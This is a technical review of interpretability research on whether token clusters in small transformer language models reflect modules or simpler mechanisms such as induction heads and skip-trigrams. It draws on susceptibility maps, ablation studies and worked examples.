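# Do token clusters in small language models show modules, or only induction heads and skip-trigrams?

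## What token clusters are and what would count as a module

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Tokens are pieces of text such as whole words, word endings, digits, punctuation marks and line breaks. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that changes during the computation. Researchers who compare these vectors find that they fall into groups, called token clusters. For example, numerals lie close to other numerals, closing quotation marks to other closing quotation marks, and variable names to other variable names. These clusters may be a sign that the network contains modules, separate parts that deal with separate kinds of token. They may also come from simple rules for copying earlier tokens or linking pairs of words, or from regularities in the text that any good predictor would learn.

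*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 write-up from the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars research training programme, is an early statement of the problem. It describes an experiment on two of Meta's OPT models, one with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and one with 2.7 billion. The researchers ran ten texts through the models: four Vox news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. They then measured how closely the vectors from different texts matched in direction. Near the end of the smaller model, vectors from the machine-learning papers resembled one another, as did vectors from code, but those from the Vox articles were not much alike. The write-up describes this as "hints of modularity" but notes that skip-trigrams or induction heads might account for most of it. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "A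 somewhere earlier, B now, so C next". An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it.

### How a transformer arrives at a prediction

Almost every model in this debate is a transformer. A transformer starts by looking up a fixed vector for each token, the token's embedding, and passes the whole row of vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at every position. The running total at a position is the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write as a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector after layer ℓ is

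h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

where h(0) is the embedding and each bracket holds what one layer contributes.

The "Attn" terms come from attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of transformed information from them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that where a head copies from is mathematically separate from what it copies. The "MLP" terms come from feed-forward blocks (multi-layer perceptrons), which work on each position separately. In the smaller OPT model, the residual stream holds 768 numbers per position. Each of the 12 layers has 12 heads and an MLP that expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons before reducing the result to 768 again. After the last layer, an unembedding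 step gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025), and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

Because the residual stream is a sum, two vectors can be close together for different reasons. Their embeddings may already have been similar, a single head may have added the same thing to both, or many components may each have added a little. The distance between the vectors can be the same in all these cases, so we can't tell from it which component is responsible.

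### Which vectors are close to which

"Token representation" has at least three meanings in the literature. An activation vector is the value of the residual stream, or of one component's output, at one position in one text, so each occurrence of a token has its own vector. A class mean is the average of these vectors over all occurrences of a token or of a category. A susceptibility vector has one entry per component, usually an attention head, and each entry measures how strongly that component's effect on the model's overall error covaries with the error on one token in context.

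These differences are easy to miss in a coloured scatter plot. The network computes the activation vector at a "7" after taking the 7 as input, and uses it to predict what comes next. The susceptibility vector for the same 7 concerns the prediction of the 7 from the text before it. Some studies of activations also sort positions by the next token, as *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) does. "Digits cluster" can therefore mean that positions holding a digit look alike, or that positions where the next token is a digit look alike.

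Averaging also hides variation among individual activation vectors. Abrahao split the total variation of activation vectors in 14 models into variation among occurrences of the same next token, among different tokens in the same category, and between categories. An algorithm had formed the ten categories from the class means, which are the average vectors for each next token. In Pythia-410M, a public research model with 410 million parameters, the shares were 84%, 6.4% and 9.6%, so a plot of class means leaves out 84% of the variation. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), which used grammatical categories and divided the variation differently, found an even smaller share for categories. Word class accounted for 1% to 3% of the variation in a token's vector, the particular word for 19% to 38%, and the context for 56% to 72%.

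Class means can thus be well separated even when the members of the classes overlap heavily. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves this for numbers. It gives each number n a vector Ar + Bm, where r is the remainder when n is divided by, say, ten (its last digit) and m is the number of tens. If A is fixed, the means for the ten last digits stay the same distance apart as B grows, but the individual numbers interleave until no linear classifier can identify the last digit much better than chance. The paper found the same effect in trained networks of about 300 million parameters. The class means for last digits were further apart in the embeddings of an LSTM, an older kind of network, than in those of a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear classifier could identify the last digit only from the transformer's embeddings.

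Even when individual activation vectors form groups, the groups may not be categories. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) counted how many of a token's nearest neighbours were other occurrences of the same word. In early and middle layers nearly all of them were, so a tight cluster in an early layer is mostly repeated occurrences of one word. The share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the last layers for the samples with the most varied vocabulary.

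Susceptibility vectors can instead separate different uses of the same token. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. The asterisk falls into different clusters depending on whether it multiplies two numbers or marks italics. They found counterparts for 259 of the clusters among features that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for extracting recurring patterns from activations, had found in a model five times the size. Some clusters may lack a counterpart because the models differ, and Gordon and colleagues warn against reading much into the match rate. Still, a cluster in one kind of vector may have no counterpart in another.

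### What a module would have to do

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) compares modularity to beauty in art, in that everyone agrees it matters, "but nobody can say exactly what it means". A workable definition of a module for token clusters has three requirements, each of which can be met without the others.

Selectivity means that the part responds to one category, or contributes to predicting it, more than to the rest. Most studies start with selectivity because it is the easiest to measure. Separability means that switching the part off worsens the model's predictions for that category and leaves its predictions for other categories roughly unchanged. Generality means that the part serves the category across its various forms. A part for numerals, for example, should act on numerals in dates, prices and exponents. If it acts only on a digit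 that follows one particular symbol, it is a part for that symbol.

Older definitions already contain much of this. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) asks whether a network uses different modules for very different functions, which is close to separability, and whether it reuses a module when the same function recurs, which is close to generality. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* proposed a blunter test: remove everything except the part responsible for code, feed the model Shakespeare, and see whether it outputs code. It also noted a weakness in the test, which is that changing the unembedding step could produce the same output while the rest of the network processed Shakespeare as before.

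Neurons are often selective for a task without being separable from other tasks, so selectivity can be misleading evidence of a module. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, treat selectivity as a proxy and test directly for damage. In one recurrent network that performed eleven tasks, some neurons were selective for particular tasks, but removing them damaged other tasks so much that the score for clean separation of two tasks was 0.00. The score rose to 0.37 when Saha and colleagues removed directions in activation space instead of single neurons, and to 0.47 when those directions did not have to be orthogonal. A module may therefore be a subspace spread across neurons that also have other functions. Single neurons are still a reasonable place to look, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse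 in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features that sparse autoencoders extract.

A positive result on all three counts would resemble the one that *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports for models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. These models used the same neurons for arithmetic problems in different formats. Disrupting the most important 0.1% of neurons for one task cut accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. This is little evidence about small models, and the domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning, social reasoning) are much broader than a category such as word endings. In GPT-2, a much weaker model that did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, Han and colleagues found only a split between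 language and everything else.

Token clustering provides evidence only about selectivity, and that evidence is partial. A cluster of activation vectors shows that information about the category is present at those positions. It doesn't show which component put the information there, what would break if that component failed, or whether the component does anything for the same category elsewhere. Susceptibility vectors are somewhat more informative because each entry belongs to a named component, but a covariance doesn't show what would happen if that component were damaged.

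The lack of a cluster is also weak evidence against a module. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy and one hard, and got both right on new data. The easy feature explained over half of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the main directions of variation showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost none for the hard one. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) analyses simple linear networks and finds, more generally, that two networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute the same function with dissimilar representations.

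Specialised neurons do not always fire together either. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) identified 15 to 20 neurons in the last MLP layer of Pythia-410M and GPT-2 XL with an outsized influence on the prediction of rare tokens. Their activity was no more correlated than that of randomly chosen neurons. Liu clustered neurons rather than tokens, and finding a group of tokens with similar vectors does not imply that a group of neurons fires together, or vice versa.

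### Why digits group together

One cluster that Gordon and colleagues found in Pythia-14M contains the digits 4, 5, 6 and 7 where they follow "**", the sign for "to the power of". This cluster has three possible explanations.

Suppose first that the model has a part for numerals. Predicting any digit uses that part, so the susceptibility vectors of different digits share a large component and lie close together.

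Now suppose the model has no such part, only attention heads that apply simple rules. The token after "**" is a digit in an algebra exercise and often "kwargs" in Python code. In the exercises, a skip-trigram would predict 4 when the current token is "**" and "Solve" appeared somewhere earlier, and similar skip-trigrams would predict 5, 6 and 7. Where expressions repeat, an induction head would find the previous "**" and raise the score of the token that followed it. All four digits would get their scores in the same way, so their vectors would be similar even though none of the heads deals with numbers as such.

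The remaining explanation would be that the clusters come from patterns in the text. The digits 4 to 7 appear after "**" in nearly the same surroundings, so any model that predicts well has to treat them nearly alike, whatever its parts. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers, just an embedding and an unembedding, would do best by approximating how often each token follows each other token. Even in that model, tokens with the same followers would tend to get similar embeddings. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived the circle formed by the vectors for months of the year from the way months occur together in text, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Fu and colleagues found a regular pattern in number embeddings, with peaks at intervals of 2, 5 and 10, and the same pattern is visible in a plain count of how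 often each number appears in the training text.

Each explanation predicts the cluster, so finding it favours none of them. Gordon and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they take the split between the two uses of the asterisk to indicate distinct computational mechanisms. In their own theory, every token in context has a profile of the patterns in the data that account for it, and tokens with similar profiles get similar susceptibility vectors. The profile depends only on the data, which is a reason for caution about inferring mechanisms. The digit 2 after "**" also has its own cluster, which would be unexpected if a single part of the model handled all numerals. But squares are much more common than other powers in most mathematical writing, and a very common exponent could be treated separately under any of the three explanations.

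The explanations also do not exclude one another. Text statistics explain why a model would learn to treat digits alike, but not which components do it. If there is a numeral module, it presumably formed because digits behave alike in text. An induction circuit is itself a specialised part, consisting of an induction head and the previous-token head that supplies it with information about what came before each position. Earlier work by Baker and colleagues linked such a circuit to a 3-million-parameter model's response to repeated sequences. The circuit could meet all three requirements for a module, with "repeated text" as its category.

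The question is often what a given part of the model is specialised for, and switching that part off can help answer it. Switching off a head that copies whatever followed the last "**" should make the model as much worse at predicting repeated names and repeated lines of code as at predicting repeated exponents. Switching off a part specialised for numerals should instead make the model worse at predicting exponents, whether or not the text repeats them, without affecting its predictions of names.

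## What induction heads and skip-trigrams can produce

Whether simple attention heads could account for a cluster depends on what such heads can do. Elhage and colleagues worked this out for transformers with one or two layers and no MLPs, whose predictions come only from the embeddings and the attention heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) later tracked induction heads through the training of 34 models, some with MLPs.

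### What one layer of attention computes

Take a transformer with a single layer of attention heads. Leaving aside a rescaling step and the model's information about position, its raw scores for the token after position i are

scores(i) = B[t(i)] + Σₕ Σⱼ aₕ(i, j) · Vₕ[t(j)]

where t(i) is the token at position i, h runs over the heads, and j runs over position i and all earlier positions. The term B[t(i)] comes from the direct path, which takes the current token's embedding straight to the unembedding. As in a transformer with no layers, it can capture only bigram statistics, that is, how often one token follows another.

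The heads contribute the rest. Vₕ[t(j)] lists how much each vocabulary token's score would change if head h put all its attention on t(j). The attention weight aₕ(i, j) scales this list. A head computes its weights by scoring the match between the current token and each available token, exponentiating those match scores, and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so the weights at any position add up to one.

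Each head thus amounts to a QK (query-key) table of match scores and an OV (output-value) table of score changes. Both tables have a row and a column for every vocabulary entry, so with the 50,000-token vocabulary of Elhage and colleagues, each contains 2.5 billion numbers.

A skip-trigram combines an entry from each table. The current token, B, has a high match score with an earlier token, A, and A's list makes C more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues found one in which an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" make "nes" more likely, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Many others depend on quirks of the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. For example, if a run of spaces forms a single token, that token shows how far a line of code is indented.

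Most heads in these one-layer models mainly copied. Attention to a token raised that token's score and, to a lesser extent, the scores of similar tokens. By one summary measure, based on the eigenvectors of the OV table, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is, roughly, a weighted set of tokens whose scores rise when the head attends to members of the set. The set could be as narrow as the different capitalisations of one word or as broad as all plural words. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, so a head can be selective for a grammatical category even if it only copies.

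The split into two tables also limits a head. The effect of a skip-trigram is a product, f₁(A, B) · f₂(A, C), in which f₁ is the attention that B gives to A and f₂ is the change that A makes to the score of C. Neither factor depends on both B and C. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose that "in" and "at" each give half their attention to an earlier "keep", and that the list for "keep" raises both "mind" and "bay" by 4. The scores of "mind" and "bay" then both rise by 2 after "in", and again after "at", so the head raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" as much as the real phrases. The direct path can partly repair the error by lowering "bay" after "in", but it does so whether or not "keep" came earlier. Elhage and colleagues call this a bug and found it often, but they say it is probably a good trade for the model overall.

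Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, prove a related result for attention without the softmax. One layer can represent any sum of pairwise effects exactly, but only if its vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. They introduce a different module for effects that depend jointly on three or more tokens. The residual stream of a small language model has hundreds of dimensions for a vocabulary of thousands or tens of thousands, so tokens have to share directions, and what a head does for one token it will partly do for others with similar embeddings.

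### How one head splits a token and groups others

The bug and the clusters have the same cause. The earlier token a head attends to determines the vector it adds at the current position, and the current token only determines how much of that vector is added. When a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", it adds the same vector at both positions, which makes them more alike.

A constructed example in three dimensions shows how strong the effect can be. The embedding of an opening bracket is (1, 0, 0) and that of a comma is (0.8, 0.3, 0). One head attends to an earlier dollar sign that opens a LaTeX formula, or to an earlier "def" that opens a Python function. It adds (0, 2.4, 0) to the current position for the dollar sign and (0, 0, 2.4) for "def".

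| Token | In mathematics | In code |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bracket | (1, 2.4, 0) | (1, 0, 2.4) |
| Comma | (0.8, 2.7, 0) | (0.8, 0.3, 2.4) |

Within mathematics, and likewise within code, the bracket and the comma lie 0.36 apart, the same distance as between their embeddings. But the bracket in mathematics lies 3.39 from the bracket in code, so an algorithm that looks for two clusters will find mathematics and code rather than brackets and commas. One head has therefore separated occurrences of the same token by role and grouped different tokens that share a role.

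Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of vectors instead of the distances between them, gives the same result. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The bracket and the comma in mathematics have a similarity of 0.99, and the two brackets have a similarity of 0.15. The "hints of modularity" in the OPT models come from this kind of comparison, and a few heads that respond to common markers of code or academic papers could have produced them.

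Class means can hide the effect or distort it. If both tokens occur equally often in mathematics and in code, their means are (1, 1.2, 1.2) and (0.8, 1.5, 1.2), which are only 0.36 apart, so the split by role disappears. If 80% of the brackets occur in code while the commas stay evenly divided, the means are 1.26 apart, even though the model is the same and only the distribution of brackets in the text has changed.

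Switching the head off would return every bracket to (1, 0, 0), which would show that the head was responsible but not that it is a part for mathematics. The head adds nothing in a text that writes its formulas without dollar signs, so it fails the test of generality. To detect this failure, an experimenter has to vary the marker while keeping the subject the same.

### Copying a sequence the model has never seen

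A skip-trigram, such as the link between "Israel", "K" and "nes", is stored in the weights because the training text contained it often enough. A copying head in a one-layer model is more flexible, but it depends on learned estimates of which tokens could plausibly come next. For example, the tokeniser keeps "Ralph" whole after a space but splits it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere, so when "R" starts a paragraph, one such head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and predicts "alph". A model needs two layers to repeat an arbitrary sequence.

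Suppose a page of algebra exercises contains a power sign followed by a 4, and another power sign a few lines later. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At the 4, it adds a transformed copy of the power sign's embedding to the residual stream, in a different subspace from the embedding of the 4. The vector at this position therefore encodes both the current token, 4, and the previous token, the power sign.

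In the second layer, an induction head computes its match scores for the later power sign. A head in a one-layer model can only compare the current token with the other tokens themselves. The induction head compares it with what the previous-token head wrote, so its match score is approximately

s(i, j) ≈ x(i)ᵀ W x(j−1)

where x(i) is the embedding of the current token, x(j−1) is the embedding of the token just before position j, and W is a matrix that gives a high value when the two are the same. The score is high at the 4, because a power sign precedes it. The head attends to the 4, and its OV table, which copies, raises the score of 4 as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, since the previous-token head's output enters through the key, which is the attended position's side of the match score. When there is no earlier occurrence to match,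 the induction head attends to the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on random tokens. The experimenter shows the model a random sequence twice and checks whether, during the repeat, the head attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's score. Learned word statistics don't help on random text, so a head that passes the test must be using the repetition. They write that the rule, which predicts B after A if B followed A earlier, works "regardless of what A and B are". Some induction heads may still favour certain kinds of token.

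Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a minimal induction circuit in a model with two layers of one head each. The model read a list of items, each followed by a label, and had to give the label for an item that was repeated at the end. They proved that training can change the weights along only 19 directions, however large the model, if all weights start at zero and the data favour no direction. In practice, only three of these mattered. One made each label attend to the item before it, another made the final item attend to the label whose item matched, and the third passed that label to the output. A model restricted to these three directions learned the task slightly faster than the full one. The items and labels were random vectors that belonged to no categories, so an induction circuit can form and work without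 categories in the data.

The circuit can still make vectors cluster. The previous-token head adds a similar component wherever the preceding token is the same, so the vectors for digits and "kwargs" become more alike when they follow a power sign. This mixing of neighbouring tokens is also one explanation for the map-like patterns that appear when a model reads random walks over a grid of words. The induction head adds a copy of the token it predicts to the current position. Since digits tend to have similar embeddings, positions where the head predicts different digits will receive similar additions.

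Susceptibility vectors could group tokens differently. If predicting a repeated token depends on the same two heads whatever the token is, then the vectors for repeated names, numbers and punctuation should all have large entries for those heads. These vectors would lie close together because the tokens are repeats, and the tokens' categories would matter less.

### How closely real heads follow the theory

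Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, tested the circuit in two-layer attention-only models and reported the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. For each head, the Redwood team measured how much the model's loss, its average prediction error, rose when they switched the head off. They then switched the head back on, replacing its attention pattern with an idealised one, and measured how much of the rise disappeared.

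A pattern that always attends exactly one token back recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head, so this head does essentially what its name suggests. For the induction head, a pattern that attends to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches of two tokens in a row, so that A B C … A B leads to C, recovered another 10%. These attention patterns leave about a quarter of the induction head's usefulness unexplained.

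The test replaced only the attention patterns and did not change what the heads had learned to copy. The Redwood team noticed that the induction head's OV table copied tokens somewhat imprecisely, also raising the scores of tokens with similar meanings. So even in a two-layer model, an induction head can carry some information about meaning.

Elhage and colleagues also revised their account of the circuit after finding that a software bug had hidden some of the links between heads in their two-layer model. The corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also relied on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. This fits the Redwood finding that longer matches help.

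### The sixteen heads of a 3-million-parameter model

Ordinary text contains much besides repetition, and most heads in a small model do something other than induction. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) classified all the heads in a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. Other researchers have mapped token clusters in the same model.

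| Type | Heads | Sorting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2, in the first layer | Attends strongly and consistently to the preceding token |
| Current-token | 1, in the first layer | Attends almost entirely to the current token |
| Induction | 2, in the second layer | On repeated sequences, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence |
| Multigram | 11, in both layers | All remaining heads |

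A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, with or without gaps, so a skip-trigram is a multigram of three tokens. Wang and colleagues named these heads after multigrams because switching the heads off mostly harms the prediction of such sequences.

To see what each head was for, they replaced its output with its average output and looked for the damage. From 100,000 samples of training text they kept the 1,000 tokens in context whose loss rose most. A program then compared each of these with four templates in a fixed order:

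1. An induction pattern, in which the next token completes a sequence from earlier in the text and the head attends to the matching place.
2. A bracket pattern, in which the next token closes something that an earlier token opened, with everything between them properly nested. Wang and colleagues counted quotation marks, "neither … nor" and "Why … ?" as brackets too.
3. A skip n-gram from a list drawn up in advance, such as "prevent … from".
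4. An n-gram, which the program accepted if the stretch from the most-attended token to the next token turned up in at least two of the cases.

Wang and colleagues labelled each head with the template that explained more of its cases than any other, even if that was only 30% of them. The order of the templates favours induction, the list of skip n-grams is incomplete, and the method misses any pattern that nobody thought of. They acknowledge some of these weaknesses, so they also inspected the cases by hand. As an independent check, they estimated at many points in training how much information it takes to specify each head's weights well enough to keep the loss low. A clustering algorithm given only these estimates sorted the heads into the same types.

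One of the multigram heads looks much like a module for closing delimiters, which were the next token in 98% of its cases. They included round, square and curly brackets, several kinds of quotation mark and the asterisks that end bold text, so the head has some generality. But it works by attending mainly to the opening mark, and predicting a closing mark from an earlier opening one is a skip n-gram, which is how Wang and colleagues classify bracket patterns. "A module for closing delimiters" and "a set of skip-trigrams" may therefore be two descriptions of the same head. The 98% also covers only the tokens whose predictions worsened most. To establish separability, we would also need to know how much predictions worsened on the rest of the text.

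The delimiter head depends partly on the first-layer multigram heads. When Wang and colleagues blocked those heads' contribution to the delimiter head's input and left their other effects in place, loss on nested brackets rose, while the effect on unnested brackets was small by the end of training. Any module for delimiters in this model would therefore have to include parts of both layers. One first-layer head that supports bracket matching by the end of training instead completed words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient" at step 8,500 of 50,000.

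The closest thing to a number head is a second-layer head that predicts numbers and prices, especially after the thousands place. It also predicts hyphenated phrases such as "first-ever", the "ago" in "years ago", and words common in historical and legal writing, such as "defamation". It looks more like a store of common phrases, many of which happen to contain numbers, than a head specialised for numerals. If numerals cluster in this model, the cluster probably comes more from several heads acting together, or from the embeddings, than from one specialised head.

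Switching off one of the two induction heads most harms the model's predictions on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters, which are common in code, while the other head matters more for repeats in ordinary prose. The code-oriented head formed several thousand training steps later. A division between code and prose can therefore arise among heads that all follow the same copying rule, and does not necessarily mean that the model has a separate mechanism for code.

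### Heads that do more than the simple rules

Even one layer of attention is more than a collection of independent skip-trigrams, because the attention weights at a position add up to one, so attention to one token reduces attention to the others. In the three-dimensional example, if a document contains both a dollar sign and "def", the head might split its attention evenly between them and place the bracket at (1, 1.2, 1.2), halfway between the two clusters. The effect of the dollar sign then depends on whether "def" is present, which no sum of separate rules can express.

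*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) gives an example of what a single layer can do with this freedom. The task is based on sentences such as "When John and Mary …, John gave … to", which should continue with "Mary". Adhikari reduced it to three names and a marker, so that the correct answer is "John" for "John Mary Mary" and "Mary" for "John Mary John". Rules of the form "A somewhere earlier" cannot solve this, since both names are present in both cases.

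A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about 50%, while one with two heads got every case right. One head added roughly the sum of the two names' vectors, and the second added roughly the correct name's vector minus the incorrect name's, so the incorrect name cancelled out. The second head's average attention changed with the order of the names. In a single layer, this change can come only from the competition for attention, because each match score involves only two positions.

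The model had only six names to handle, and every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so the perfect score doesn't show that it could handle a new name. Position also makes the task easier than it looks, because a rule that uses position only has to raise the scores of the names in the first two places and lower the score of the name in the third. Without positional information, the two-head model's accuracy was about 70%. The result is still a reason not to equate "one layer" with "skip-trigrams", since a pair of heads can separate names by their role in a sequence. In a plot of activation vectors, that separation might look like a grammatical category.

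Induction can also go beyond exact repetition. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same circuit could complete patterns in which the earlier tokens are only similar to the current ones, as when a model translates a sentence word by word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found heads that copy whole words and their meanings. They searched for heads that copy multi-token words, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from just before the word would recur and inserted it into a run on a text without the earlier copy. If this raised the probability of "ax" one step later, the head had to be carrying more than the next token.

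The heads that scored highest on this test overlapped little with those that copied single random tokens. They attended to the end of the earlier word rather than to its next token. Feucht and colleagues call them concept induction heads. Switching them off in Meta's Llama-2-7b made the model worse at translation and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but left its copying of nonsense intact. Switching off the token induction heads did the reverse, a pattern known as a double dissociation. With 32 token induction heads off, the model paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied word for word.

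Feucht and colleagues also recorded the outputs of 80 concept induction heads while the model translated a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted those outputs while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. These heads carry something close to a word's meaning, independent of language, so they could put words that share no tokens in the same cluster.

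It isn't clear how much of this applies to small models. The models that Feucht and colleagues studied have at least 16 times as many parameters as Pythia-410M and more than 2,000 times as many as the model that Wang and colleagues sorted. The effect of switching off token induction heads was also least clear in Pythia-6.9B, the only one of the four from the same family as the small Pythia models. But if small models have even a weak form of concept induction, the standard test on repeated random tokens could miss it. An experimenter might switch off every head that the test identifies, find a cluster of related words still in place and conclude that induction played no part in it, even though the heads that copy meanings were still active.

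## Maps of token clusters in very small models

Three papers from Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, contain the most suggestive evidence for modules in small language models. They map tokens by their susceptibility vectors, in which each entry corresponds to a named part of the network. The maps contain clusters of similar tokens, such as exponents, closing quotation marks and runs of spaces. Two of the papers study the two-layer model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, and the third studies Pythia-14M.

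### One number per head

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced the measure. They disturb the trained weights w\* slightly, many times over, and record two things. One is the rise in the model's average loss L when the disturbance affects only the weights of one component C, such as an attention head. The other is the gap between the loss ℓ on one token y in one context x and the average loss. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of the two:

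χ(C, xy) = −Cov[L(w) − L(w\*), ℓ(xy; w) − L(w)]

Baker and colleagues disturb the model by sampling weights w with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²), where L is the loss, w\* is the trained weights, and nβ and γ are constants. Weights that raise the loss a lot or lie far from the trained ones are therefore rare. In practice, they draw these samples by taking noisy training steps from the trained model.

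The minus sign makes the result easy to misread. Suppose three disturbances to a head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and widen the gap for a certain exponent by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The covariance is about 0.007, so the susceptibility is about −0.007. Disturbances to this head that raise the average loss raise the loss on the exponent even more. Baker and colleagues say that a head with a negative value "expresses" the token, meaning that it helps to predict it. If the gap narrowed as the average loss rose, the value would be positive, and they would say that the head suppresses the token, perhaps by favouring an alternative.

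Repeating this for every head gives each token in context a vector, with 16 entries in the 3-million-parameter model. Baker and colleagues report that susceptibilities correlate very little with a token's loss or with the rise in that loss after ablation. They take this as a sign that the measure adds something new. But the low correlation also means that the model may not need a head for exponents even if that head has a strongly negative value for them, so the vectors cannot establish separability.

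### Eight patterns and sixteen heads

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, computed these vectors for 260,000 tokens in context, 20,000 from each of 13 kinds of text, including code, patents, legal opinions and emails. They coloured the tokens by eight patterns: word starts, word parts, word ends, repeated pairs of tokens, spacing, delimiters such as brackets, formatting marks, and numerals. They mapped the vectors with UMAP, a method that reduces many dimensions to two or three and is designed to keep near neighbours together. The map shows a long, thin body with coloured stripes, which they call the "rainbow serpent".

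Nearly all of the variation runs along the length of this body. The first principal component, the direction in which the vectors vary most, accounts for 95.19% of the variance, the second for 2.62% and the third for 0.58%. Tokens at one end of the body have high values in nearly every head, and tokens at the other end have low ones. Baker and colleagues had analysed the two layers separately, using six of the patterns, and found that the first component accounted for 95.34% and 99.14% of the variance. Word ends, repeated pairs and closing brackets had broadly positive values, while word starts and spaces had negative ones. The researchers suggest that this reflects how the model learned to divide text into words.

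A direction that all heads share can't separate one module from another. Part of it may come from how the researchers estimate susceptibilities. The formula for each head includes the average gap between a token's loss and the overall loss while the whole network is disturbed, and this average is the same for every head. A token whose prediction is unusually fragile is therefore shifted in the same direction in all 16 entries. Word ends and repeated pairs are usually easy to predict in an intact network, and could have positive values in most heads for this reason, without any head making them harder to predict.

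The second component is more informative. It separates repeated pairs from word ends in each layer, and it gives one sign to the previous-token, current-token and induction heads and the opposite sign to the others. This happened in all four versions of the model, each trained from a different random starting point (seed), even though different heads formed the induction circuit in each. Wang and colleagues could also see the circuit form, as the second component's share of the variance among repeated pairs rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500 of the 50,000 training steps.

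Baker and colleagues say their method separates "functional modules", but the best-supported separation, between the induction circuit and everything else, is by mechanism rather than by a category such as numerals. The third component comes closest to a category. It accounts for 0.73% of the variance in the first layer and 0.11% in the second. Closing brackets have a strong weight in it, and the five heads with the opposite sign include three that earlier ablations had linked to matching brackets. Baker and colleagues say this correspondence is less clear than the one for induction.

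Numerals form a visible streak on Wang and colleagues' map, but among the principal components they stand out only in the fifth, which accounts for 0.28% of the variance. The stripes also result partly from how the researchers defined the patterns. Five of the eight patterns depend only on the token itself, so a map that merely placed occurrences of the same token together, with similar tokens nearby, would already have stripes for these five. The definition of a word end, however, depends on the next token, which the model has not yet seen when it makes its prediction.

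Wang and colleagues suggest that the stripes arise because "overlapping, but distinct" sets of heads deal with the different patterns. This is possible, but the same set of heads could also produce different vectors. Suppose that two heads each help to predict both names and numerals, with average vector entries of (−2, −1) for names and (−1, −2) for numerals. Names and numerals would form two clusters, but switching off either head would worsen predictions of both.

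The four seeds produced very similar maps, although their heads had different functions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the overall layout partly results from the architecture and the training text. If so, the layout is poor evidence of how any one model divides work among its heads.

### A cluster ordered by the number of spaces

The most unexpected feature of the map is a cluster that Wang and colleagues call the spacing fin. It consists of spacing tokens, mostly single spaces, that follow other spacing tokens. The longer the run of spaces before a token, the further the token lies from the main body. The longest run in the sample had 665 spacing tokens before the one being predicted.

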